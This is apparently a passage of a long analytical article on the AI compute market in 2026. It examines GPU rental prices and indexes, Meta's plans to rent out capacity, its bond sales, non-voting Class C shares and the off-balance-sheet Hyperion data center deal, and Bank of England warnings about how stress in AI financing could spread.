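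Douglas's second point is harder to answer. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft already store their data and run much of their software with those companies, so adding AI there is easier than sending the data to Meta. Zuckerberg conceded in July that selling to large companies was a "somewhat different muscle". Meta's relationships with millions of advertisers should help it sell business agents, but they will help much less with a bank that wants to know where its records are stored and whom to call when the service fails.

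Competitors might also hesitate to depend on Meta. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta explores cloud infrastructure business* that Meta's intended buyers included its rivals. A rival that rents chips from Meta helps pay for Muse, and it could lose those chips if Meta needs them for Meta's own models.

AI developers have so far accepted that risk. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which offer competing AI products. Google rents from SpaceX even though it has one of the world's largest clouds and designs its own chips. Developers can protect themselves by spreading their work among several suppliers and encrypting their data. When computing power is scarce, turning down a rival's machines may mean turning away customers. In a glut, developers could be choosier, and Meta would probably be among the first suppliers they dropped.

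Douglas also expected cheap data centers in Saudi Arabia to make American ones unattractive within about two years. Cheap power alone couldn't do that, because even free electricity would save less than 5% of the $13.3 billion rent in OpenAI's contract. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $610 million at 7 cents each. Chips, which Saudi Arabia also has to buy, account for most of the cost.

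He also cited local opposition as a reason to avoid building in the United States. But if communities do block new data centers, the ones Meta has already built will become more valuable. A large new supply from the Gulf would most hurt the sites Meta has yet to build and any lease that came up for renewal after two years.

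## What GPU rental prices say about scarcity

Rental prices don't support the claim that computing power had stopped being scarce by July 2026. The H100, the chip ZeroHedge's source was watching, cost about 8% less to rent in early August than at its peak in May, but by September its rental price had passed that peak. Newer chips cost far more to rent in early December than they had in the spring. But signs of a surplus appeared in late November, soon after new American rules cut off many Chinese customers.

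### How a GPU gets its price

The same chip rents at several prices at once, mainly because customers commit for different lengths of time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into three parts:

- Short-term rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand machines, which customers can start and stop when they like.
- Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Start-ups and smaller AI developers are the usual customers.
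- Long-term contracts usually run for five years. Large AI developers use them to reserve 50 megawatts or more at a time, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Most GPU rentals are on contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices. Prices for one-year contracts react fastest to a shortage, because smaller companies then compete with large developers that have run out of their own capacity.

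On-demand prices react slowly. A provider usually holds its price steady as usage rises and falls, then cuts it if too many machines sit idle or raises it if they are all taken. The on-demand price can therefore be flat even when there are no GPUs left to rent.

Customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour. In October 2026, the Chinese internet company Tencent was reported to be renting 100,000 AI chips from Oracle for five years for about $7 billion (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That is $1.60 per chip per hour, an estimated 43% below the standard rate for an H100. In August, five-year H100 contracts were already about 40% cheaper than one-month ones. Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting, but if they are H100s, it got little more than the usual discount for a long commitment, so the low price isn't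 clear evidence of a glut.

Hourly prices also help check the rents per gigawatt that Meta might charge. At 24,000 chips per 50 megawatts, a gigawatt holds about 480,000 chips, so each dollar of hourly rent per chip comes to $4.2 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out at roughly $3.20 per chip-hour. Radio Free Mobile's figure of $37.7 billion a year per gigawatt is equivalent to about $9, close to the short-term rental price of a new chip in December 2026.

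### What an index measures

Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing power, publishes one of the best-known rental indexes, with a separate price for each chip type. It collects the prices that data centers and their customers have agreed on and adjusts them for hardware differences, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. In May 2026, Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced plans for futures contracts that would pay out based on the index. The companies claim it was the first compute index to use only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*.

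Completed transactions are better evidence than advertised prices, but an index based on them doesn't include demand from customers who can't find a chip to rent. An index of short-term rentals also excludes five-year contracts and the chips that companies such as Meta buy for themselves.

Other indexes use different evidence. In July, CF Benchmarks (2026) published a method for an H100 index that uses advertised on-demand prices and excludes reserved contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and combines their answers with online prices.

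Measures of GPU rental prices can differ widely. In mid-October, one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Switching between indexes partway through a comparison can therefore make it look as if prices changed when they didn't.

### From falling prices to a sold-out market

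H100 rental prices fell for two years before they rose. SemiAnalysis's combined index for the chip fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that newer, smaller providers drove much of the decline in GPU rents by undercutting Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, whose prices stayed largely unchanged. Hyperscalers' capex kept rising as rents fell, so cheaper rentals don't necessarily end a boom.

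The table shows H100 prices in dollars per hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices the firm collected.

| Period | Combined index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
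| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of the price range for one-year GPU rental contracts rose by 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, and on-demand machines sold out. The combined index, which gives extra weight to the hyperscalers, fell by 4 cents, so an investor who followed only that index would have missed the shortage.

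That March, SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none. Customers ordering new machines had to wait until June or July, and all the capacity due to open before August or September was already booked. SemiAnalysis helps customers find GPUs, so it benefits from interest in the rental market, but the same survey had also recorded the long decline in rental prices before the shortage.

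Along with demand, limited supply pushed up GPU rents. Memory became so expensive in January that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations.

### What happened after the June dip

Rich Privorotsky, the Goldman Sachs trader quoted by ZeroHedge, said around the end of June that the H100 index was "rolling over". Ornn's H100 price had reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then fallen by between 3% and 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). It was $2.69 in early August.

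By 7 September the H100 rental price was $3.28, up 22% in a month and 12% above the May record. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the increase to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's latest chips and turned to the H100. The price had moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within those 30 days, so a decline over a couple of days in June could easily have been ordinary fluctuation.

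The H200 is an improved H100. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and the B300 is a later Blackwell chip. The table gives short-term prices for 2026 in dollars per hour.

| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Late April | – | 3.15 | 4.95 |
| 25 May | 2.94 | – | – |
| Mid-June | – | 3.47–3.78 | – |
| Early August | 2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
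| Mid-October | 2.74 | – | – |
| 28 November | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 |
| Early December | – | – | 8.92 |

The March and April prices come from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who gave the H200's price as a discount to the B200's. The mid-June range is from FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), and the late November prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes didn't name an index for its October or November figures, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little. All the other prices are from Ornn.

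The H100 cost almost the same in late November as in late May, but the newer chips became much more expensive. Ornn's B200 price rose 40% in the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. SemiAnalysis's B200 price rose 20% over the same period, from $5.52 to $6.62. Their latest prices differ by more than $2, but both rose sharply after ZeroHedge suggested that scarcity was over.

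FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected heavy downward pressure on the H200's rental price by January 2027, when the chip would be two generations old. But the price nearly doubled between June and late November.

### Why an older chip gets cheaper

Even a long decline in the H100's rental price wouldn't necessarily mean that the world had too much computing power. Providers might have installed more chips, a newer chip might do the same work for less, or customers might want less computing power, and each cause would leave different evidence.

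| Cause | Prices of newer chips | Chips in use | Waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| More supply | Fall | More | Shorter |
| Better new chips | Can hold steady | Fewer old chips, more new ones | Can stay long for new chips |
| Weaker demand | Fall | Fewer | Shorter |

GPU rental prices can fall because supply grows or because demand weakens, and the number of chips in use helps distinguish the two. That number rises when providers open new data centers and cut prices to fill them, and it falls along with prices when customers lose interest.

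Comparing prices per unit of work shows how a better chip affects the rent on an older one. If an H100 produces 10 million tokens an hour and a newer chip produces 30 million, renting the newer chip for $6 an hour works out to 20 cents per million tokens. An H100 then has to rent for $2 an hour or less to compete. If the newer chip's rent drops to $4.50, the H100's has to drop to $1.50, even though customers want as many tokens as before.

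Comparing rental prices across contract lengths shows how long people expect a change to last. A brief lull lowers short-term prices but not long-term ones, because providers don't want to lock in a discount for years over a slow month. A surplus that providers expect to last lowers both.

### Testing the dip

Newer chips became more expensive to rent over the summer, with H200 prices rising 21% to 31% between mid-June and 7 September. On that evidence, neither oversupply nor a general fall in demand can explain the dip in H100 prices.

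Better new chips don't explain it well either. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September, calculated the rental cost of producing a million tokens with two models that anyone can download. Llama-2-70B uses all of its parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120b uses only a small part of its parameters. The costs below are in cents, based on short-term rental prices on 1 September, with every chip fully used.

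| Chip | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 28 | 12 |
| H100 | 26 | 27 |
| H200 | 32 | 35 |
| B200 | 16 | 15 |

Tokens from an H100 cost 63% more than tokens from a B200 on the first model and 80% more on the second. The H100's rent would have had to fall by about 40% to match the B200's cost per token. Customers were paying more per token to use an older chip, which makes sense if they couldn't get enough new ones. Some may also have had small jobs that needed only one cheap chip, or software they didn't want to adapt.

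The A100, a generation older than the H100, did surprisingly well on gpt-oss-120b, although that comparison combines tests from different setups. A100 rentals also provide the best evidence on the number of chips in use. According to Ornn, on-demand providers listed 13% more A100 capacity on 1 September than on 1 March, and the share that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%. Rented capacity therefore grew by about 37% while the price rose by 20%, so demand must have grown. Ornn doesn't claim that demand for downloadable models was the cause, and its figures cover only the on-demand providers it tracks.

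Long-term prices are less encouraging for anyone planning a data center. In August Ornn put the price of a one-year B200 contract at 97.9% of the one-month price, a three-year contract at 69.1% and a five-year contract at 53.8%. If a long contract simply averages the prices expected over its life, these figures give an implied price for the later years:

Implied price for months 13 to 36 = (36 × three-year price − 12 × one-year price) ÷ 24

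The result is about 55% of the one-month price, and the same method gives 31% for the fourth and fifth years. This suggests Ornn expected B200s to stay scarce for about a year and then become much cheaper.

That doesn't have to mean a glut, because chips age and providers accept lower rents from reliable customers whose contracts help them borrow. The prices are also estimates by Ornn's analysts, so nobody was necessarily offering to trade at them. Still, they suggest that short-term rents could fall by half even if demand keeps growing.

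### Supply grew quickly, and rents still rose

High GPU rents are evidence of strong demand because many new chips are reaching the market. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling about every nine months. In November it estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips do that work better.

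Over roughly the same period, the midpoint of the H100's one-year price range rose by 30%, from $1.85 in July 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026. With so much new capacity, rental prices would have fallen sharply if demand had stayed flat, so demand must have grown at least as fast as the supply that customers could use.

Some of the capacity in Epoch's estimate may not have been usable yet, because the group counts chips when suppliers sell them, and some may still have been in warehouses. Chip supply may soon exceed what data centers can install, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Rents could then stay high while unsold servers pile up, because buildings and electricity, not chips, would be in short supply.

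Memory also limits the supply of servers. The market research firm IDC estimated in December that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of the available memory capacity. As long as memory is scarce, server makers can't easily build more machines when rents are high. When memory becomes plentiful, rents may fall even if people use AI as much as ever.

Cloud companies' order backlogs, the contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled, also point to strong demand. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $392 billion as of the end of September 2025, while Amazon reported about $200 billion for its cloud business and Google reported $155 billion for its own. Microsoft said it expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026.

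Those figures are too old to show what happened after July. Backlogs also depend heavily on whether a few AI developers can pay, and resold capacity can appear in them twice. Meta's negotiations in December for two more large supply contracts are more recent evidence that big buyers still wanted capacity.

### Chips became dearer and tokens cheaper

Spending by AI companies' customers looks more worrying. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. Cheap downloadable models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. AI use surged, but growth in spending on it slowed sharply.

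A GPU rental index can rise while the companies paying the rent earn less. If the price of a token falls by half and customers use 60% more tokens, they spend 20% less. But the provider has to process 60% more tokens, which takes 60% more computing power unless its software becomes more efficient. The extra demand for computing power then pushes up rental prices.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model could now do much of their work. Ramp's data covers only its own customers' payments, but heavy users are worth watching because other companies may copy them.

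Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis argued then that AI tools were worth five to ten times what customers paid for them, which would leave ample room for GPU rents to rise. By November, competition had passed much of that value on to customers.

Rental prices show that chips were scarce, but not that the companies renting them were making money. AI developers can pay high rents for as long as investors cover their losses. If investors stop, developers will give up chips no matter how many people use their products. That would fit ZeroHedge's argument about investors losing patience much better than its argument about capex overshooting token demand.

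### The spare chips of November

In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, the kind of rental that Tencent had arranged with Oracle. This left providers with machines to rent to other customers. Finn Puklowski, chief executive of the neocloud General Compute, estimated that perhaps 1 gigawatt of capacity might return to the market. He considered that a lot, but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. Meta alone had contracted for more than five times as much in the first half of the year.

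Charlie Shiner, who heads markets at Ornn, described a slight, one-time drop in on-demand prices, and Steve Hou, head of research at the index company Silicon Data, had found no sign of weaker demand. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus and several weeks of falling rents. Both accounts could be right, since a price can rise by 40% over three months and still slip in the last few weeks. Brokers may also notice a surplus before it shows up in the indexes, because published prices often lag the contract market.

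Some of the evidence has no obvious connection to China. According to brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet machines they had rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

SpaceX's new price was still 23% above Ornn's price for a B200. In July, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Google was paying SpaceX more than even the short-term market rate. The 29% cut therefore brings SpaceX closer to the rest of the market and doesn't show that the whole market has fallen by that much. The cut is worse news for Meta, whose supporters had used SpaceX's prices to estimate what Meta could earn. The return of chips by a customer as large as Anthropic is the best sign so far that demand could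 be easing, though Anthropic may have left for cheaper machines elsewhere.

The export rules should cause rents to drop once and then settle. If rents keep falling into 2027 and more developers return chips, weaker demand will be the more likely explanation. In early December the decline was only a few weeks old and hardly visible in the indexes, and it came almost five months after ZeroHedge's post. In July, rents for every chip in the table were about to rise, so the claim that scarcity had already ended doesn't fit the data.

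## How the building is financed and how trouble could spread

Meta's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capex. It has stopped buying back shares, sold almost $55 billion of bonds within nine months and moved much of the cost of its Hyperion data center into a separate company. It is also preparing to sell non-voting shares. Meta can easily carry its current debt, so a funding squeeze would first hurt weaker companies that borrow on the strength of contracts with Meta and other large customers.

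### Filling the gap between capex and cash

A company's cash changes over a year as follows:

Change in cash = free cash flow + new borrowing + shares sold − dividends − buybacks − other payments

Meta's free cash flow is close to zero, so it has to use savings, borrowing or new shares to pay for anything free cash flow would normally cover. Dividends take about $5.4 billion a year, and the taxes Meta pays when employees receive shares take about $17.4 billion a year at the pace of early 2026. These two items alone would leave it $15 billion to $27 billion short in 2026, roughly what it borrowed that spring.

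The gap will grow if analysts are right about capex. Meta's operations brought in $96.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*) and should bring in about $142 billion over the full year. The table, in billions of dollars, assumes that the full-year amount grows by 15% a year and uses analysts' July capex forecasts.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 163 | 188 |
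| Capex | 210 | 265 |
| Dividends and taxes on employees' shares | 23 | 23 |
| Shortfall | 70 | 100 |

The two shortfalls add up to $170 billion, nearly twice the cash and securities Meta held in June 2026. Meta's management reached a similar conclusion in May, when it showed the board forecasts that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, beginning as early as that fall, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

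### Bonds and the end of buybacks

Meta had no bonds outstanding until August 2022. On 30 October 2025 it sold $30 billion in bonds in six parts, and investors placed orders for about $125 billion. The shortest bonds, due in 2030, pay 4.2% a year, the ten-year bonds pay 4.875%, and the longest, due in 2065, pay 5.75%. Interest on the whole sale comes to about $1.5 billion a year. Meta borrowed another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

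| End of | Cash and securities ($ billion) | Long-term debt ($ billion) | Cash minus debt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 44.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| December 2025 | 81.6 | 58.7 | 22.9 |
| March 2026 | 81.2 | 58.7 | 22.5 |
| June 2026 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 6.6 |

Meta's cash position looks stronger than it is because borrowing has raised its cash and securities to $90.3 billion. Without the spring bond sale, they would have fallen by nearly $16 billion in the second quarter, to about $65 billion. The $90.3 billion excludes restricted cash, which Meta can't freely spend and which grew from $3.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.8 billion in June.

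Even so, the debt is small relative to Meta's income. It equals about 63% of the $133 billion that operations brought in over the year to September 2026. At an average interest rate of 5%, interest would cost $4.2 billion a year. Meta's operating profit over the same 12 months was almost 19 times that, even after the legal charges.

Ending buybacks saved Meta nearly as much as the spring bond sale raised. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares and usually cancels them, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Meta spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025, and by the end of September 2026 it had gone a full year without one.

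### What Class C stock is for

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a new type of share, Class C, that carries no votes. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Mark Zuckerberg owns mostly Class B shares, which have ten votes each, so he controls about 60.6% of the votes with about 13.4% of the company. If he sells Class B shares, they turn into Class A and lose their extra votes.

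Meta plans to give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they hold after the change takes effect on 19 January 2027. This raises no money, but it creates a market for Class C shares so that Meta can sell more of them later. Rijo quotes Meta's filing, in which the company says it expects "equity offerings from time to time", depending on market conditions.

Shares, unlike bonds, never have to be repaid and pay no fixed interest, so selling them is the safest way for Meta to fund a long and uncertain project. But each sale shrinks existing owners' stakes. If Meta were worth $1.5 trillion and sold $100 billion of new stock, they would be left with about 94% of the company and its future profits.

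*Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta can use its Class C shares to pay employees and buy companies as well as to raise money. Share-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026. When Meta pays employees in voting shares, Zuckerberg's share of the vote shrinks, though for years buybacks more than offset this. Paying them in Class C shares lets Meta leave buybacks suspended without reducing his control.

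The new shares also help Zuckerberg's own finances. A wealth tax that California put to voters in November could have cost him $12 billion, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). He can sell a fifth of his Class C shares without giving up any votes. To sell the rest, he must sell or convert an equal number of voting shares.

Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The company therefore didn't need a new class of stock to fund the next few years of building. Zuckerberg told the board committee negotiating with him that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, and settling the terms took eight months and 33 meetings.

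The committee wrote that it was acting now because fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had created "an increasingly challenging environment for raising capital", and Meta should be ready before others absorbed what was left. The committee was justifying a change that favored the controlling shareholder, so it had reason to stress the urgency. It also said that Meta had enough capital for its current needs. But a company as profitable as Meta was worried about competition for investors' money, which it hardly needed earlier in the boom.

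### How Hyperion stays off Meta's balance sheet

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta plans more than 2 gigawatts of capacity there at first and up to 5 gigawatts eventually. In October 2025 it announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would pay for most of the construction. The arrangement works like this:

1. Meta and the Blue Owl funds set up a joint venture to own the campus. Meta puts in the land and the unfinished buildings, and the funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. Meta also takes out about $3 billion in cash.
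2. Beignet Investor, a company set up to hold Blue Owl's share, borrows $27.3 billion by selling bonds, mostly to the asset manager Pimco. The bonds pay 6.58% a year and fall due in 2049.
3. The venture spends about $27 billion on buildings, power equipment, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the construction.
4. Meta rents the whole campus from 2029, for four years at first, with options to extend. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds.
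5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to a limit. This promise is a residual value guarantee.

A company must include a venture's debt in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's results and bears a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta concluded that it doesn't control this venture. Once the lease begins, Meta will record the rent it owes on its balance sheet, but only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. It must record a cost for the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay.

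If the venture repaid $27.3 billion at 6.58% in equal yearly installments over 20 years, it would need about $2.5 billion a year in rent. Four years of that rent, discounted at 5%, is worth about $8.8 billion. By this rough calculation, Meta would report a liability of less than a third of the debt its rent supports.

If Meta then left in 2033, the venture would still owe about $24 billion. If the campus could be sold for $15 billion, Meta would have to cover the $9 billion shortfall, subject to the guarantee's terms and limit. Meta can therefore leave the lease but would still bear most of the loss in value. A glut of data centers would give Meta a reason to leave, but it would also raise the cost of leaving by lowering the campus's sale price.

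Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal criticized this accounting in November 2025. Meta builds the campus, runs it and will be its only tenant, which looks a lot like control. Weil also saw a tension between Meta's assumptions, because the less likely Meta is to renew the lease, the more likely it is to pay on the guarantee. It seems safer for an investor judging the risk to treat the venture's bonds as Meta's own debt.

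Meta pays extra for the flexibility. The bonds it sold in its own name two weeks later, due in 2045, pay 5.5%, about 1.1 percentage points less than the $27.3 billion of debt on the building. That difference comes to nearly $300 million in the first year, which Meta will have to cover through its rent.

Arrangements like this also make capex a less reliable sign of a slowdown, because a company could report flat capex while its partners build more for it. Most of Hyperion's $27 billion in construction costs will never appear in Meta's capex, although the servers inside will. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the equipment cost in the earlier rental example, filling 2 gigawatts would cost Meta another $70 billion.

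### Adding up what Meta owes

Meta's June balance sheet also included $28.7 billion of rent owed on operating leases, which it doesn't count as debt. With the Hyperion bonds, the total looks like this:

| Obligation | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Long-term debt | 83.7 |
| Operating leases already on the balance sheet | 28.7 |
| Hyperion venture's bonds | 27.3 |
| Total | 139.7 |

The total is 67% more than the reported debt and slightly more than a year of operating cash flow. It is too high in one respect, because Meta wouldn't owe the full $27.3 billion unless the campus became worthless and the guarantee covered all of it. But it leaves out contracts for computing power that hasn't been delivered yet, and those may well be larger than anything in the table. Meta took on $107 billion of new contractual commitments in one quarter.

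### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England reports twice a year on threats to Britain's financial stability. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to another.

The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, would issue $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data center operators, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies the Bank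 counted as hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

Meta's spring bond sale was only about 8% of the $305 billion in bonds, and bonds pay for less than half of the construction. Gerut reports that analysts expected technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, almost twice as much as in 2025. Even if all $305 billion went into data centers, it would cover less than two-fifths of the $790 billion.

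The Bank also estimated the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and backup loans. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes this total as "not a tally of losses already recognized". Much of it is for chips and buildings that the companies expect to use. But the companies made these commitments on the assumption that AI revenue would keep growing, and they would still have to honor many of them if it didn't.

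The Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make the borrowing that funds it more expensive. Government bond yields in several rich countries are close to their highest in two decades. Companies pay a margin above those yields, so Meta could pay more interest on its next bonds than on last year's, even if investors trust it just as much.

### How a loss would travel

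If Meta kept its 2027 capex at $140 billion instead of raising it to the $210 billion analysts expected, it would still be building as fast as in 2026, but its suppliers would miss out on $70 billion of expected sales. Some of them may already have borrowed to build factories for those orders. Chipmakers and server makers would lose sales first, because Meta places many of its orders with them late.

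Neoclouds would have more time because their customers sign long contracts. CoreWeave announced in September 2025 that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion for computing power through 2031. A neocloud can use such a contract to borrow most of the cost of the chips, then repay the loan from the customer's payments. As long as the customer honors the contract, a fall in market rents doesn't matter much to the lenders.

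The risk comes when the contract ends, or earlier if the customer has the right to leave. If a neocloud still owes $3 billion then and the chips sell for $2 billion, the lenders lose $1 billion and the neocloud's owners lose whatever they invested in the chips. The neocloud may also have been counting on a second contract to pay for machines it has already ordered. Lenders would then charge other neoclouds more, including those whose customers had stayed.

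Guarantees can bring a loss back to the company that seemed to have passed it on. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers through April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. The guarantee makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, and CoreWeave spends much of what it borrows on Nvidia's chips. If demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips while also paying for idle ones. This is what the Bank means by circular financing, and outsiders can't easily see who would bear the loss.

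Private lenders, which lend money from investors such as pension funds and insurers instead of bank deposits, could spread trouble between otherwise unrelated projects. A lender that loses money on one data center may refuse to finance the next. Lenders can also become more selective without taking a loss. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, a private lender, would not back a $10 billion data center in Michigan meant for Oracle. Oracle said the developer had chosen a different investor, so the refusal alone didn't stop the project, but it might have if every lender had become cautious.

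Bondholders can lose money even if nobody defaults. Some Meta bonds, for example, pay 5.75% until 2065. If investors began to demand 6.75% on similar bonds, the price of each $100 of this debt would fall to about $86. An insurer that held its bonds to the end would still receive every payment, but an investor who had borrowed to buy them might have to sell them immediately, along with other assets. The Bank worries that falling share prices could likewise force hedge funds to sell government bonds.

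So far the wider damage has been small. In one week of November 2026, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Share prices partly recovered, and the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited. That is reassuring about falling share prices, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a large borrower couldn't refinance its debt.

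### Could Meta simply stop building?

Meta's defenders can point out that it is short of cash only because it chooses to build so much. If it cut capex to the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025, it would have about $61 billion of a year's operating cash flow left, or $38 billion after dividends and taxes on employees' shares. It could then repay all of its June debt in little more than two years, which few companies that borrow on this scale could do.

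Meta's signed contracts weaken that reply because the company would still owe rent on outside computing power. If the $107 billion of commitments from that one quarter were all rent, spread over five years, Meta would owe about $21 billion a year. That would leave only $17 billion a year for paying down debt, and repayment would take about five years. This assumption is pessimistic, since some of the money may be for equipment or may replace spending Meta would have made anyway. But the estimate also assumes that advertising revenue holds up, which it might not in a recession.

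Credit ratings supported the optimistic view when Meta began borrowing heavily. In October 2025, the rating agency S&P rated Meta AA−, three steps below its top grade. Investors accepted a yield on Meta's 40-year bonds 1.1 percentage points above that on US government debt. They wanted 2.25 points above government debt on the Hyperion bonds, though S&P rated those only one step below Meta and Meta's rent and guarantee backed them. This extra yield over government debt, called the spread, compensates lenders for taking on more risk and for holding bonds that may be harder to sell.

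By November 2026, the Bank had found that spreads were wider for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI, EconoTimes reports. Higher interest costs hardly matter to a company with Meta's profits, but they can make a project unprofitable for a neocloud that borrows most of the money for its chips. If a lack of funding stops construction, it will probably do so first at companies like these, perhaps while Meta is still selling bonds easily.

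## Whether investors reward a slowdown and whether any company has slowed

Investors punished Meta for its spending several times in 2026, but no hyperscaler has yet made a deliberate cut that would show whether investors reward restraint. Microsoft came closest in October. It spent less than analysts had expected and its shares rose, but it blamed the lower spending on late deliveries and said it still couldn't meet demand. Analysts expect the industry's capex to grow by about half in 2027. Only neoclouds seem to be slowing, as they find it harder to borrow and build.

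### How a boom could end while demand is rising

ZeroHedge argues that investors could bring about a slowdown even if demand doesn't fall. In its scenario, one hyperscaler cuts spending without hurting its business, its free cash flow recovers, and investors bid up its shares. Executives at the other companies see this and cut spending too, so orders for chips, servers and rented computing power fall short of what suppliers planned for.

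Whether investors reward a cut depends on what they think of the spending it would prevent:

Change in the company's value = capex saved − what investors think that capex would have been worth

Suppose a company cancels $50 billion of capex. Its market value should rise by $10 billion if investors expected each dollar to produce 80 cents of value, and fall by $10 billion if they expected $1.20. The change in share price after a capex announcement therefore roughly measures how much value investors expect from the next dollar of spending, as long as no other news comes out at the same time.

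It is less clear that rivals would copy the cut. If hyperscalers are spending mainly to keep up with each other, a cut by one makes it safer for the rest to spend less. But in a shortage, a company that cuts leaves chips, electricity and customers for its rivals. If Meta gave up its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips, Google might take it and spend more than it had planned.

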